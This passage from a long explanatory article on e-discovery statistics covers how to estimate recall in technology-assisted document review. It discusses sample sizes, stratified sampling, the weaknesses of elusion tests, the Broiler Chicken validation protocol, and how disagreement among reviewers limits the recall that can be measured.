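| ±2.5 points | 1,537 | 76,850 | 984 | 49,200 |

Assuming 80% recall when choosing the sample size is a small risk. If recall turns out to be 60%, a sample with 246 responsive documents has a margin of error of about 6 points instead of 5. Halving the margin takes four times as much reading. Collection size hardly affects the sample needed, so a collection of ten million documents at the same richness would need almost the same sample.

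The mistake about 385 has large effects in practice. In an example on the legal publishing site JD Supra, legal data specialist Lilith Bat-Leah describes a lawyer who reads a sample of 383 documents and finds only 8 responsive, 6 of which the software had found. Estimated recall is 75%, but the exact confidence interval runs from about 35% to 97%. The second part of the article, ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, estimates that a party with 3% richness and a true recall of 89% would need to read around 5,000 documents to measure recall within five points. Cautiously assuming a recall of 50% would raise that to nearly 13,000.

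Some courts and parties have handled this correctly. In July 2012, Judge Rebecca Doherty of the Western District of Louisiana issued a protocol for technology-assisted review in the *Actos* litigation over a diabetes drug (eDiscovery Daily, 2012). According to Levine, the parties agreed to start with a random sample of 500 documents to get a first estimate of richness, then enlarge it until it held at least 385 relevant documents.

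A federal court's *Order on ESI and Document Production* (2020) required a producing party to test a random sample of the documents its search terms had not selected, sized for 95% confidence and a 4% margin of error. The standard formula gives a sample of 601 documents. That margin applies to the share of unselected documents that are responsive, and mistaking it for a margin on recall would be a serious error.

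Ahmadia and colleagues state that the 385 must be responsive documents. They then suggest that when richness is below 10%, samples of 1,000 to 3,000 or more will keep the interval within five points. This is about right just below 10%, where 3,000 documents contain nearly 300 responsive ones. At 2% they contain about 60, and if the review found 48 of those, the exact interval runs from about 68% to 89%. Their worked example uses a much richer collection, at 25%, where a sample of 1,600 documents contains 400 responsive ones. If the review found 350 of those, recall is 87.5%, give or take about three points. A sample of the same size from the invented collection would contain only about 32 responsive documents.

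### The estimate and the lower bound

The 80% in the running example is a *point estimate*, the single figure estimated from the sample. The 64% at the bottom of the interval is a *lower bound*. A party may also calculate a one-sided bound, which puts the whole 5% risk of error at the bottom instead of splitting it between the two ends. For 32 out of 40, that bound is about 67%. People loosely describe any of these three figures as "recall at 95% confidence", so a recall figure should come with the counts used to calculate it.

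A larger sample raises the lower bound of the confidence interval even if the point estimate stays the same. Dimm compares a review that found 300 of 400 sampled responsive documents with one that found 80 of 100. The first has a point estimate of 75% and an exact confidence interval of 70.5% to 79.2%. The second has a point estimate of 80% and an interval of 70.8% to 87.3%. The lower bounds are nearly the same, so a requesting party that would accept the first result as proof of at least 70% recall has no reason to reject the second.

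The smaller sample carries a different risk, which falls on the producing party. If true recall is 80%, the review will almost certainly have found at least 300 of the responsive documents in a sample that contains 400. In a sample that contains 100, there is only about an even chance that it found at least 80.

An agreement to reach 75% recall is unclear unless it specifies whether the point estimate or the lower end of the confidence interval must reach 75%. If it is the point estimate, the invented review passes by finding 32 of the 40 responsive documents in the sample. If it is the lower end of the exact interval, the review must find 36 of the 40, or 90%. A review with a true recall of 80% would find that many only about 8% of the time, and one with a true recall of 90% would still fail more than a third of the time. With 400 responsive documents in the sample, finding around 80% would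 be enough. Testing the point estimate gives a mediocre review a fair chance of passing by luck, while testing the lower end requires the producing party to make up for uncertainty with a larger sample or higher recall.

Reporting only the point estimate also encourages small samples. Webber points out that a party checking its own work has a perverse incentive to sample less, because it is then less likely to find a document it missed.

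### Sampling some parts more heavily

When richness is low, most documents in a simple random sample are non-responsive and have no effect on the estimate of recall. In the running example, this is true of 1,960 of the 2,000 documents. *Stratified random sampling* can make better use of the same amount of reading. The party divides the collection into non-overlapping parts, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. It can sample some strata more heavily than others, as long as it corrects for this afterwards.

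The correction scales each sample up to the size of its stratum. If a stratum has N documents and the party reads n of them and finds r responsive, the estimated number of responsive documents in the stratum is N × r / n. Estimated recall is the sum of these estimates over the strata that the review selected, divided by their sum over all strata.

The simplest division has two strata, the selected documents and the discard set. Suppose the party reads 400 of the 27,000 selected documents and finds 237 responsive, then reads 1,600 of the 973,000 discarded documents and finds 7. The selected documents then contain an estimated 27,000 × 237 / 400, or about 16,000, responsive documents, and the discard set contains an estimated 973,000 × 7 / 1,600, or about 4,260. Estimated recall is 16,000 / (16,000 + 4,260), or about 79%. Dividing 237 by 244 without scaling up the samples would wrongly give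 97%.

This design requires reviewing 2,000 documents, the same number as the simple random sample, and its 95% interval for recall is hardly narrower, at about 65% to 89%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 7 missed documents in the sample. The sample could easily have contained 4 or 11, and each missed document represents about 600 in the collection.

To improve the estimate, the party has to find more of the missed documents. The software's ranking helps because most of them rank not far below the cut-off. The party could divide the discard set into three strata, using the bands from the earlier table of cut-offs, and read a larger share of the upper ones. Here is one plausible set of results.

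| Stratum | Documents | Sampled | Responsive in sample | Estimated responsive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 27,000 | 200 | 119 | 16,065 |
| Next 23,000 in the ranking | 23,000 | 300 | 26 | 1,993 |
| Next 50,000 | 50,000 | 300 | 6 | 1,000 |
| Remainder | 900,000 | 1,200 | 1 | 750 |
| **Total** | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 152 | 19,808 |

Estimated recall is 16,065 / 19,808, or 81%, and the interval is now about 70% to 87%. A simple random sample would have to be about twice as large to give an interval this narrow. The estimate is weakest in the last stratum, where the one responsive document found stands for 750. Finding two among the 1,200 documents sampled there would have lowered estimated recall to 78%, and finding none would have raised it to 84%.

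The gain depends on how well the software ranks the documents. If it had scored many responsive documents near the very bottom, few would appear in the upper strata, and the estimate would again depend on a handful of responsive documents found in the bottom stratum. The method would still be valid because it samples that stratum at random, but the interval would be wider.

Ahmadia and colleagues consider a simple random sample adequate for most cases, and recommend stratifying when there are specific reasons to expect different results in different parts of the collection. Their main objection to stratifying is complexity, since a judge can easily follow "32 out of 40" but usually needs someone to explain the weights in a stratified estimate. That seems a good reason to keep the sample simple at 25% richness, but at 2% stratifying saves reviewing a couple of thousand documents.

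### Intervals for a stratified sample

With a simple random sample, recall is an ordinary proportion, so any of the three standard confidence intervals works. A stratified estimate is a ratio of weighted sums, and its errors are lopsided. In Webber's example, a review selected 2,000 documents, of which 1,000 were responsive, and left 3,000 responsive documents among the 100,000 it did not select, so true recall is 25%. An evaluator reads 100 documents from each group.

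On average, the unselected sample contains 3 responsive documents. Suppose the selected sample contains 50, so that the estimate for the selected part is correct. Each responsive document in the unselected sample represents 1,000 in the unselected part. With three of them, estimated recall is 1,000 / 4,000, or 25%. With five it falls to 17%, with one it rises to 50%, and with none it is 100%. Undercounting the missed documents raises the estimate much more than overcounting lowers it. Across all possible samples, the average estimate is 31%, six points too high. The bias is worst when samples are small and responsive documents are rare in the unselected part. Both conditions are common in litigation.

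Webber then tested nine ways of putting an interval around the estimate. The simplest treats the sampled responsive documents as if the evaluator had drawn them all at the same rate. Another assumes that the estimate follows a symmetrical bell curve, as the official results of the Text REtrieval Conference's legal experiments did. The method Webber recommends, called the beta-binomial, works through simulation:

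1. For each stratum, the evaluator starts with a weak assumption about how many responsive documents it contains, then updates this with the sample. The result is a spread of plausible totals, each with a probability.
2. The computer draws one total at random from each stratum's spread and calculates the recall that those totals imply.
3. It repeats the second step 40,000 times, which took about 50 milliseconds on a 2012 computer, and sorts the results.
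4. After the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% are cut off, the remaining range is the interval.

To compare the methods, Webber simulated reviews whose true recall was known and counted how often each method's 95% interval contained it. In the simulations that imitated legal searches, with large collections, low richness and a wide range of recall, the simplest method's intervals contained the true recall 70% of the time on average, the bell-curve method's 86%, and the recommended method's 95%. The recommended method's intervals averaged 28 percentage points wide, against 23 for the bell-curve method, whose intervals were narrower because they left out some of the uncertainty.

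The bell-curve interval did well in many simulations but was badly wrong in some, particularly when responsive documents were rare in the unselected part. An evaluator cannot tell from the sample alone whether a case is one of these. The interval can also include impossible values. For one team in the 2009 legal experiments, with an estimated recall of 78%, it ran from 49% to 107%, even though the team was known to have missed relevant documents. The recommended method gave 45% to 93%.

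Webber also studied how to divide a fixed amount of reading between selected and unselected documents. Putting 20% of the reading into the selected documents and 80% into the rest gave nearly the narrowest interval for recall in most conditions. This split makes the estimate of precision less certain, so a party that needs to prove both recall and precision must read more.

### When the sample contains no missed documents

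A review may have missed responsive documents even if a sample of the documents it didn't select contains none. In that case, the bell-curve method estimates recall at 100% with a margin of error of zero, which wrongly implies that the search was complete. Finding none in the sample does limit how many the review could have missed, and the *rule of three* is a simple way to calculate that limit.

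Suppose a share u of a large set is responsive. The chance that one random document is non-responsive is 1 − u, and the chance that n of them all are is (1 − u)ⁿ. The largest u that is still reasonably compatible with finding nothing is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − u) = ln(0.05), or about −3. For small u, ln(1 − u) is close to −u, so u is about 3 / n. If a sample of 300 documents contains no responsive ones, a party can say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the set is responsive. With a sample of 150, the limit is about 2%. The approximation is close even for fairly small samples: for a limit of 10%, it gives a sample size of 30 documents, and Levine's exact calculation gives 29.

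In the four-stratum example, suppose the 1,200 documents sampled from the bottom 900,000 had contained nothing responsive. The upper limit on the stratum's responsive share would be 3 / 1,200, or 0.25%, which is 2,250 documents. The stratum actually contains 1,000 responsive documents, and a sample of 1,200 would miss all of them about 26% of the time. A party that entered zero for that stratum could leave out up to 2,250 responsive documents, when the whole collection holds only 20,000.

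The rule also applies to recall. If a simple random sample contains 40 responsive documents and the review had found all of them, it missed at most about 3/40 of the responsive documents in the collection, so recall is at least about 92.5%. If the sample contains only 8 and the review had found them all, the point estimate is still 100%, but the exact lower limit is about 69%. Both limits are one-sided 95% bounds. To match the lower end of a two-sided 95% interval, the 3 becomes about 3.7.

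## Why can a test of the discarded documents report near-perfect recall for a poor review?

Sampling every part of a collection takes time, so many producing parties sample only the discard set. This is called an *elusion test*. It usually comes at the end of a continuous active learning review, once reviewers have stopped finding many responsive documents. The party draws a random sample of the documents nobody has read, and lawyers judge each one. Multiplying the responsive share of the sample (the elusion rate) by the size of the discard set gives an estimate of how many responsive documents the review missed, and the party then calculates

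recall = documents coded responsive / (documents coded responsive + estimated responsive documents in the discard set)

Suppose reviewers in the invented case have coded (marked) 16,000 documents as responsive, and a sample of 2,000 from the 973,000 in the discard set contains 8 responsive ones. Elusion is 0.4%, which implies about 3,900 missed documents and recall of about 80%. O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues (2024) write in *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* that many lawyers consider this test the industry standard, and they give 2,395 documents as a typical sample size.

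### Low elusion with low recall

A common mistake is to subtract the elusion rate from 100% and call the result recall, so that 3% elusion becomes 97% recall. In an example from Ahmadia and colleagues, a collection of 1,000,000 documents contains 100,000 responsive ones. The review selects 100,000 documents, of which 55,000 are responsive, and discards the other 900,000, of which 45,000 are responsive, an elusion rate of 5%. Recall is therefore 55%, although subtracting elusion from 100% would give 95%.

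An even worse review can have an even lower elusion rate. If a party discarded the whole invented collection unread, its recall would be zero, but its elusion rate would be 2%, because 2% of the collection is responsive.

The correct relationship is

recall = 1 − (elusion × size of the discard set / all responsive documents)

Subtracting elusion from 100% therefore gives recall only if the discard set contains exactly as many documents as there are responsive documents in the whole collection. In the invented example, the discard set is about 49 times that size, so every tenth of a percentage point of elusion lowers recall by nearly five percentage points.

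The same sample result can also imply different levels of recall, depending on how many responsive documents reviewers have already found. In ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, Lilith Bat-Leah imagines two reviews that each leave 100,000 documents unread. In both, a sample of 383 unread documents contains 5 responsive ones, so the unread set probably holds between 400 and 3,000 responsive documents. Recall is then between 91% and 99% if reviewers have already found 30,000 responsive documents, but between 57% and 91% if they have found only 4,000.

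### Documents that reviewers read and rejected

A party can do this arithmetic correctly and still get a badly wrong answer, because the elusion formula leaves out responsive documents that a reviewer read and wrongly rejected. Those documents are not in the discard set, so nobody samples them, and they are not among the documents coded responsive.

Relativity's *Review validation statistics* tells users of its review platform that the calculation assumes earlier coding decisions are correct, and recommends that they run their own quality checks. The confidence interval beside the recall figure does not account for coding errors.

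Suppose the software in the invented case gives reviewers the top 50,000 documents, which include 18,000 of the 20,000 responsive ones. The discard set contains the other 2,000. The table compares the elusion test's estimate of recall with actual recall for reviewers of varying skill, assuming that the elusion sample is accurate and that reviewers never accept an irrelevant document.

| Share of responsive documents that reviewers recognise | Responsive documents found | Recall by elusion test | Actual recall |
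|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18,000 | 90% | 90% |
| 90% | 16,200 | 89% | 81% |
| 70% | 12,600 | 86% | 63% |
| 50% | 9,000 | 82% | 45% |

When reviewers miss half the responsive documents they review, actual recall falls by half, but the recall estimated from the elusion test falls by only eight points.

Reviewers' mistakes can affect the discard set too. The software learns from their decisions, so if they keep rejecting emails that describe the valve as "weeping", it will move similar emails down the ranking, and some will end up unread. A random sample of the discard set may contain a few of these emails, but if the same reviewers judge the sample, they will probably reject them again.

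### Five million documents

Douglas Forrest, an executive at the e-discovery company ILS, works through a larger hypothetical case in ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*. Forrest has advised plaintiffs' lawyers, who usually request the documents, in several large cases. In his example, reviewers have read 1,000,000 of 5,000,000 documents and coded 250,000 as responsive and 750,000 as non-responsive. The party then samples both of these groups and the 4,000,000 unread documents.

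| | Coded responsive | Coded non-responsive | Unread | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Sampled | 500 | 500 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Responsive in sample | 450 | 200 | 40 | 690 |
| Estimated responsive | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 | 605,000 |

An elusion test samples only the unread documents. It assumes that all 250,000 documents coded responsive are responsive and adds the estimated 80,000 missed ones, so recall is 250,000 / 330,000, or 76%. With all three samples, recall is 225,000 / 605,000, or 37%. Forrest's table gives a total of 530,000 responsive documents, but his calculation uses 605,000, the sum of the three estimates.

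The 95% confidence interval for the elusion-test figure runs from about 70% to 81%, and the better estimate is more than 30 points below that range. A bigger elusion sample would only have narrowed the interval around the wrong number.

If the party corrected only for the 25,000 documents that reviewers wrongly accepted, recall would fall from 76% to 74%. Almost all of the total drop comes from the 300,000 documents that they wrongly rejected.

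Forrest chose a severe error rate to make his point. The reviewers in his example saw 525,000 responsive documents and rejected 57% of them. The law firm Redgrave studied a real set of opioid-industry documents. According to Cormack and Grossman, first-pass reviewers rejected 34% of the documents in that set that an expert considered responsive. A review there scored 100% on an elusion test but 64% on a blind sample of everything. If Forrest's reviewers had also missed 34%, and the other figures had stayed the same, recall would have been about 53%, which is much better than 37% but still 23 points below what the elusion test would show. Forrest suggests several reasons reviewers make so many mistakes, including staff turnover and coding instructions that change partway through the review.

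### The *Broiler Chicken* protocol

Forrest took his sample sizes from a real case. In January 2018, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), issued an order on how the parties should search for documents and check the results. Maura Grossman signed it as special master, an outside expert whom a court appoints to help manage part of a case. For a review that used software, the check works as follows:

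1. The producing party divides its documents into those the review identified as responsive, including privileged ones, those a person coded non-responsive, and those the software excluded from human review.
2. It draws 500 documents at random from those identified as responsive, 500 from those coded non-responsive and 2,000 from those the software excluded.
3. It mixes all 3,000 into a single sample, with nothing to show which group a document came from or how anyone had coded it.
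4. A lawyer who knows the case and the requests judges every document in the sample. This can be someone who worked on the original review, as long as they cannot see the earlier decisions.
5. The party scales up the results to estimate the number of responsive documents in each group.

The recall formula is then

recall = F / (F + W + U)

where F is the estimated number of responsive documents found, W the number that reviewers wrongly rejected and U the number that the software excluded. Forrest used the same formula to reach 37%.

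Blind judging also changes how a strict judge affects estimated recall. In an elusion test, the number of documents found is fixed before the sample is judged, so each borderline document the judge rejects raises the estimate. In the *Broiler Chicken* protocol, a strict lawyer rejects borderline documents in all three groups, which lowers both the number found and the number missed.

The order also applies to reviews without software. These have no group of excluded documents, so the party samples 500 documents coded responsive and 2,500 coded non-responsive. A party that thinks these samples are disproportionate can ask for smaller ones.

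Under the order, whether a review is adequate depends on which documents it missed as well as on its estimated recall. Recall of 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review, but a lower figure can be acceptable and a higher one inadequate. The producing party must therefore give the requesting party a copy of each responsive, unprivileged document in the sample that it had not already produced or marked for production. If the missed documents are mostly duplicates or of marginal interest, the parties may agree that the review is finished. If a substantial number are new and important, the review continues and the producing party may have to repeat the check. Some courts have since ordered other parties to follow this protocol, while others have accepted elusion tests.

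### Two tests of the same reviews

O'Halloran and colleagues, including Grossman and Cormack, compared the two approaches on real reviews. The administrators of a failed Irish insurance company were suing its former auditors for about $1 billion, and the auditors had asked for documents in 55 categories. The team merged these into ten broader categories and took 169,000 documents from the files of three important people. Ten experienced barristers, paid at commercial rates, reviewed the documents for each category twice, with a break in between, once with Grossman and Cormack's continuous active learning tool and once with a commercial provider's tool. They were to stop when fewer than 5% of the documents were responsive in three consecutive batches of 200.

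The team tested the provider's tool with the elusion test that the provider recommends. The barristers who had done the review judged the sample, and then independent reviewers judged the same documents. To check the results, an independent reviewer also judged a blind sample of 5,600 documents for each category. It included documents that each tool had found, both those coded relevant and those coded not relevant, and 1,600 that neither tool had found. The lawsuit settled before the team could finish, so only six categories had both kinds of test. All the figures below are recall for the provider's tool.

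| Category | Blind sample | Elusion test, original reviewers | Elusion test, independent reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 94% | 94% |
| 3 | 69% | 89% | 98% |
| 4 | 54% | 40% | 54% |
| 5 | 24% | 40% | 32% |
| 7 | 42% | 67% | 93% |
| 9 | 55% | 91% | 40% |

When the original reviewers judged the elusion sample, the recall estimate was 16 to 36 points higher than the blind sample's in five of the six categories and 14 points lower in category 4. Independent reviewers did not solve the problem, since they raised the estimate for category 7 by 26 points and lowered the estimate for category 9 by 51.

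Category 10 had no blind sample, but the document counts suggest that the elusion test overstated recall. The barristers found about 8,100 responsive documents with the provider's tool, and the elusion test estimated recall at 89%, which implies a total of about 9,000. With the other tool, they had already coded about 23,500 documents responsive when the settlement ended their review.

*Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, a companion paper by Harbison, Grossman and colleagues, suggests that lawyers judging an elusion sample apply a stricter standard, consciously or not, than they did during the review. They know that the documents are supposed to be non-responsive and that each responsive one they find will lower recall. In category 6, the request was so ambiguously worded that they could justify marking practically every document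 in the sample as non-responsive. The two elusion tests estimated recall for that category at 98% and 100%.

There are good reasons not to rely on the exact size of these gaps. Two of the researchers developed the competing tool, which scored higher in every completed comparison, and the team was running the tests partly to persuade a court to accept the tool. The companion paper gives different blind-sample figures for the same reviews without explaining why. For category 3 it gives 88% instead of 69%, which reduces the gap with the original reviewers' elusion test from 20 points to one. The recall formula printed in the main study divides counts of sampled documents without mentioning that they must be scaled up to the size of each group, although the study cites *Broiler Chicken*, where that step is essential.

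O'Halloran and colleagues conclude that lawyers should stop using elusion tests immediately. Their argument that a couple of thousand documents are a negligible part of a collection of millions is weak, because a random sample's margin of error hardly depends on the size of the collection. They are right that low richness makes the estimate unstable, but this is equally true of the 2,000 unread documents in the *Broiler Chicken* sample. Their objections to trusting the original coding and to letting reviewers assess their own work are much stronger.

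### When an elusion test is enough

Elusion tests remain popular for practical reasons, which Bat-Leah gives in the ACEDS article on sample sizes. Every document in the sample contributes to the elusion estimate, so the sample size is easy to calculate. The party can also train the software on all its reviewed documents, because it does not have to hold some back as a control set.

In her example, reviewers have found 4,000 responsive documents, 100,000 remain unread, and the party wants to show recall of at least 75%. To reach that, it must have missed no more than 1,333 responsive documents, or 1.33% of the unread ones (the elusion rate). A sample of 1,078 unread documents with no more than 7 responsive ones would show that the true rate is below 1.33%. If the sample contains only 3, recall is between 83% and 99%. Measuring recall from a sample of the whole collection would take far more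 reading.

Bat-Leah's examples specify that the attorneys code with perfect accuracy. The elusion test works well if they come close to that. In the table of reviewers above, its recall estimate is only eight points too high when reviewers recognise 90% of responsive documents. The producing party therefore needs evidence that its reviewers are that accurate. Ordinary quality control can provide some of this evidence if senior lawyers reread a random sample of rejected documents without knowing how the reviewers coded them.

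An elusion test can also measure something narrower than recall of all responsive documents. Suppose reviewers recognise 70% of the responsive documents they read, both in the review and in the elusion sample. At that rate, they would recognise 1,400 of the 2,000 responsive documents in the discard set, so the test would put recall at 12,600 / 14,000, or 90%, when actual recall is 63%. The 90% is the share they found, by reading a twentieth of the collection with the software's help, of the 14,000 responsive documents they would have found by reading all 1,000,000.

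That comparison may be what a producing party cares about most, since the alternative to software is often having the same reviewers read everything. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, argue that recall estimates are useful only for comparing methods, and valid only when they rest on independent judgements. They propose two ways to compare a software-assisted review with exhaustive manual review by mixing blind judgements into the review itself, and apply them to the Irish litigation. A reviewer who can't tell a test document from an ordinary one has no reason to judge it more strictly. An elusion test at the end of a review lacks this protection, so even the narrower comparison may be too favourable.

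Ahmadia and colleagues take a middle position. For reviews that use continuous active learning, they treat the discard set as the main concern and accept either elusion testing or a sample spread across the range of the software's scores. When a review combines several methods, they recommend one random sample of the whole population.

An elusion test often saves little time. The *Broiler Chicken* sample of 3,000 documents is only about 600 larger than the typical elusion sample, and takes about 12 more hours to read at 50 documents an hour. At that rate, Forrest's reviewers would have spent 20,000 hours on their million documents. The *Broiler Chicken* protocol does require a lawyer who knows the case well, whose time costs more than a first-pass reviewer's, and a party with a few thousand documents to review may reasonably object.

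### Search terms before the software

Filtering by keyword before the software starts can lower end-to-end recall much further. If the search terms find 50% of the responsive documents and the review finds 70% of those, end-to-end recall is 50% × 70%, or 35%, as Forrest's ACEDS article points out. The two rates multiply because the review can only find documents that the search terms let through.

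In Forrest's larger example, the software showed reviewers 87% of the responsive documents and they recognised 43% of those, so the review found 37% overall. If search terms had removed half of the responsive documents before the software started, end-to-end recall would have been about 19%, but an elusion test of the unread documents would still have given a recall of 76%.

The *Broiler Chicken* protocol does not solve this problem, because it covers only the documents left after keywords or other filters and assumes the parties have already established that this collection is adequate. The order leaves search terms to negotiation, in which the producing party proposes terms, the requesting party suggests changes, and either can take a dispute to the special master. The requesting party can also ask for certain people's email to go to the software without keyword filtering.

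Grossman and Cormack later criticised vendors and commentators who want to validate the software but not keyword searches or manual review. To validate its keyword search, a party also has to sample the documents that matched no keyword.

In the invented case, suppose 20,000 documents are responsive and the search terms match 200,000 documents, including 10,000 of the responsive ones. The review finds 7,000 of those. The other 10,000 responsive documents are among the 800,000 that didn't match, or only one in 80. A random sample of 2,000 unmatched documents would take 40 hours to read and contain about 25 responsive ones, though it could easily contain as few as 16 or as many as 37. Even if the party knew all its other figures exactly, its estimate of end-to-end recall could therefore be anywhere from about 28% to 42%, well short of the 70% it would have reported for the review alone.

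## Whose judgement decides which documents count as responsive?

In every method of estimating recall from a sample, a lawyer must read the sampled documents and decide which are responsive. The resulting figure compares the review with that lawyer's decisions. Another competent lawyer would have judged some of the documents differently and arrived at a different recall for the same review.

Researchers usually measure agreement between two people by their *overlap*, also called the Jaccard index. It is the number of documents that both call responsive, divided by the number that at least one of them calls responsive. Suppose two lawyers read the same 1,000 documents. The first marks 100 as responsive and the second marks 80, including 60 that the first also marked. Together they mark 120 documents, so their overlap is 60 / 120, or 50%. They give the same answer on 94% of the documents, but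 only because both reject 880 of them.

If the first lawyer's decisions are the standard, the second has 60% recall and 75% precision. If the second lawyer's decisions are the standard instead, the first has 75% recall and 60% precision. F1 is 67% either way, because it always equals 2 × overlap / (1 + overlap).

### How much professionals agree

Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, studied disagreement among the people who judge documents for the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), most of them former National Security Agency analysts. For each of 48 search topics, the person who wrote the topic judged the documents first, and two other assessors then rejudged a sample. Their average overlaps with the first assessor were 42% and 49%.

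Even these figures overstate the overlap across all the documents, according to *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (Webber, Chandar and Carterette, 2012). The samples included 91% of the documents that the first assessor had accepted but only 14% of those the first assessor had rejected, so they left out most of the documents that only a second assessor would have accepted. Correcting for this lowered the overlaps to about 30% and 35%.

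Lawyers working on a real request agreed even less. The 225-attorney review was Verizon's response to the US Justice Department, which was examining Verizon's purchase of the telephone company MCI. It took four months and cost $13.6 million. About two years later, for *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (2010), Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot had two teams of five experienced reviewers judge a random sample of 5,000 of the documents again, without seeing the original decisions.

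| Pair | Both said responsive | Only the first did | Only the second did | Overlap | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original review and Team A | 238 | 250 | 971 | 16% | 76% |
| Original review and Team B | 263 | 225 | 1,175 | 16% | 72% |
| Team A and Team B | 580 | 629 | 858 | 28% | 70% |

The last column has the same weakness as plain accuracy, since a team that marked all 5,000 documents non-responsive without reading them would have scored 90% against the original review.

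With the original review as the standard, Team A had 49% recall and 20% precision. With Team A as the standard, the original review had 20% recall, although attorneys had read every document. Roitblat and colleagues doubted that anyone knew which documents were truly relevant, so they calculated recall only to allow comparison with other studies. Much of the disagreement was probably about how broadly to read the request, since the original review marked 10% of the sample as responsive, Team A 24% and Team B 29%.

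An expert can also disagree with his own earlier decisions. Roger Christman, a senior archivist for the state of Virginia, had reviewed 401,960 emails from Governor Tim Kaine's administration before the state published those open to the public. Cormack and Grossman (2017), in *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall*, asked him to judge a sample of 2,798 again at least two years later, without seeing his first answers. His two sets of decisions overlapped by 81% on which emails fell under a legal hold (a duty to preserve evidence) about the Virginia Tech shooting, 60% on which were archival records, and 64% on which records the state should restrict. Decisions by different people overlap far less, but even the person best placed to judge these emails was inconsistent.

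### Mistakes and different readings

Some disagreements are mistakes by tired or distracted reviewers, and others come from different interpretations of the request. Better supervision might reduce the mistakes, but differences in interpretation may have no right answer. An earlier analysis by Grossman and Cormack attributed most errors in a TREC legal experiment to clear failures to follow the instructions. Webber, Chandar and Carterette object that the analysis covered only decisions that participants had appealed, and that participants appealed only what they considered obvious mistakes.

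Lawyers also have reasons to interpret the same request differently. In the 2008 TREC legal experiments, senior lawyers settled disputed decisions. In a passage that Roitblat and colleagues quote, these lawyers said that how broadly they define responsiveness depends on who is asking, how risky the document is to produce, and how willing the client is to be challenged for producing too little. A lawyer might therefore judge the same email differently for two different opponents.

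In the Irish insurance litigation, Harbison and colleagues saw these interpretations diverge. Four barristers reviewed documents for one category in parallel, at about the same speed, using continuous active learning. All four should have started to run out of responsive documents at about the same time. In their 35th batches, however, they marked 3%, 25%, 59% and 100% of the documents as relevant. The barrister who marked 100% was still marking 86% in the 47th batch and did not drop to 10% until the 52nd. A team that stops when responsive documents become rare could therefore stop much earlier or later depending on which barrister is reading.

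The barristers had ample guidance and could consult their briefing notes throughout. Even so, some came to associate certain phrases with relevance, usually wrongly, while others formed a broader idea of the category from the documents they had already seen. To detect this drift, the team also gave each reviewer 10% of a partner's documents. Partners agreed on between 56% and 97% of these shared documents, depending on the review. For one category, one pair agreed on 89% and another pair with similar experience agreed on only 56%. The team could quickly see from the shared documents which reviewers were diverging, but this check could not prevent it.

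The reviewers also disagreed about documents that were not borderline. They graded about 2,400 documents in each of three categories, using four grades from "strongly agree" to "not relevant". In one category they differed by at least two grades on 20% of the documents. In another, one partner chose "strongly agree" and the other "not relevant" for 113 documents.

More detailed instructions may not make assessors agree more often. In *Effect of written instructions on assessor agreement* (Webber, Toth and Desamito, 2012), two assessors judged some TREC legal documents from a general description of the topic and others from detailed guidelines. The detailed guidelines did not significantly increase agreement, either between the two assessors or with the official judgements. Two people are too few to settle the question, but the Irish experience is consistent with the result.

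### The ceiling on measured recall

When first-pass reviewers have the final say and someone else assesses the result, disagreement between them limits the recall that the review can achieve. Measured recall is the share of the assessor's responsive documents that the reviewers see, multiplied by the share of those that they accept. If the reviewers reject a third of the documents that the assessor considers responsive, measured recall is at most about 67%. A party that had promised 75% recall could not reach it with better software or even by reading the whole collection.

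In this situation, the party may gain more by getting its reviewers to agree more closely with the judge than by improving its software. If the software shows reviewers 80% of the responsive documents and they accept two-thirds of those, recall is 53%. Perfect software would raise recall to 67%. Getting the reviewers to accept 90% of the responsive documents they see would raise it to 72% with the original software.

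In the opioid documents that Redgrave studied, the first-pass reviewers rejected 34% of what the expert accepted, so no process that gave them the final say could exceed 66% recall. The review reached 64%. Cormack and Grossman calculate that the software had shown the reviewers 97% of the documents the expert considered responsive, so the reviewers' decisions caused nearly all of the misses.

Cormack and Grossman's 2017 paper found the same pattern across many topics, using the judgements from Voorhees's experiment. It treated the original assessors' decisions as the standard and another assessor's decisions as the reviewer's. On average, the software selected 22,911 of the 567,528 documents, including 94% of the relevant ones. After the reviewers rejected some of the selected documents, recall was 55%. Had they reviewed the whole collection, it would have been 57%.

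Voorhees suggested 65% recall at 65% precision as a practical upper bound on search performance, because that is about how well people agree with each other. That bound is reasonable when one person's choices are judged by another, but a method that combines several judgements can exceed it. In the 2009 TREC legal experiments, two software-assisted methods reached about 80% on both measures, as judged by a senior lawyer whom the teams could consult.

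Software can agree with an expert more closely than the people who trained it do. In the Redgrave data, a program trained on the first-pass reviewers' decisions had a 36% overlap with the expert, compared with 32% for the reviewers. The difference is small, the sample contained only 73 responsive documents, and the program was Cormack and Grossman's own. Still, the result is evidence against the common belief that software must amplify its trainers' mistakes. Isolated errors can partly cancel out when a model learns from thousands of decisions, but a misreading shared by all the reviewers would not.

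### How a few wrong calls distort a low-richness sample

Whoever judges the validation sample also makes mistakes. When few documents are responsive, wrongly marking a document responsive has a very different effect from wrongly marking one non-responsive. In the invented collection, a random sample of 2,000 documents contains about 40 responsive ones, of which the review found 32. The other 1,960 are non-responsive, and the review discarded nearly all of them. The table shows average results for judges who make different mistakes, assuming the mistakes fall evenly across the documents.

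| What the judge gets wrong | Documents judged responsive | Of those, found by the review | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.0 | 32.0 | 80% |
| Rejects 30% of responsive documents | 28.0 | 22.4 | 80% |
| Accepts 1% of non-responsive documents | 59.6 | 32.2 | 54% |
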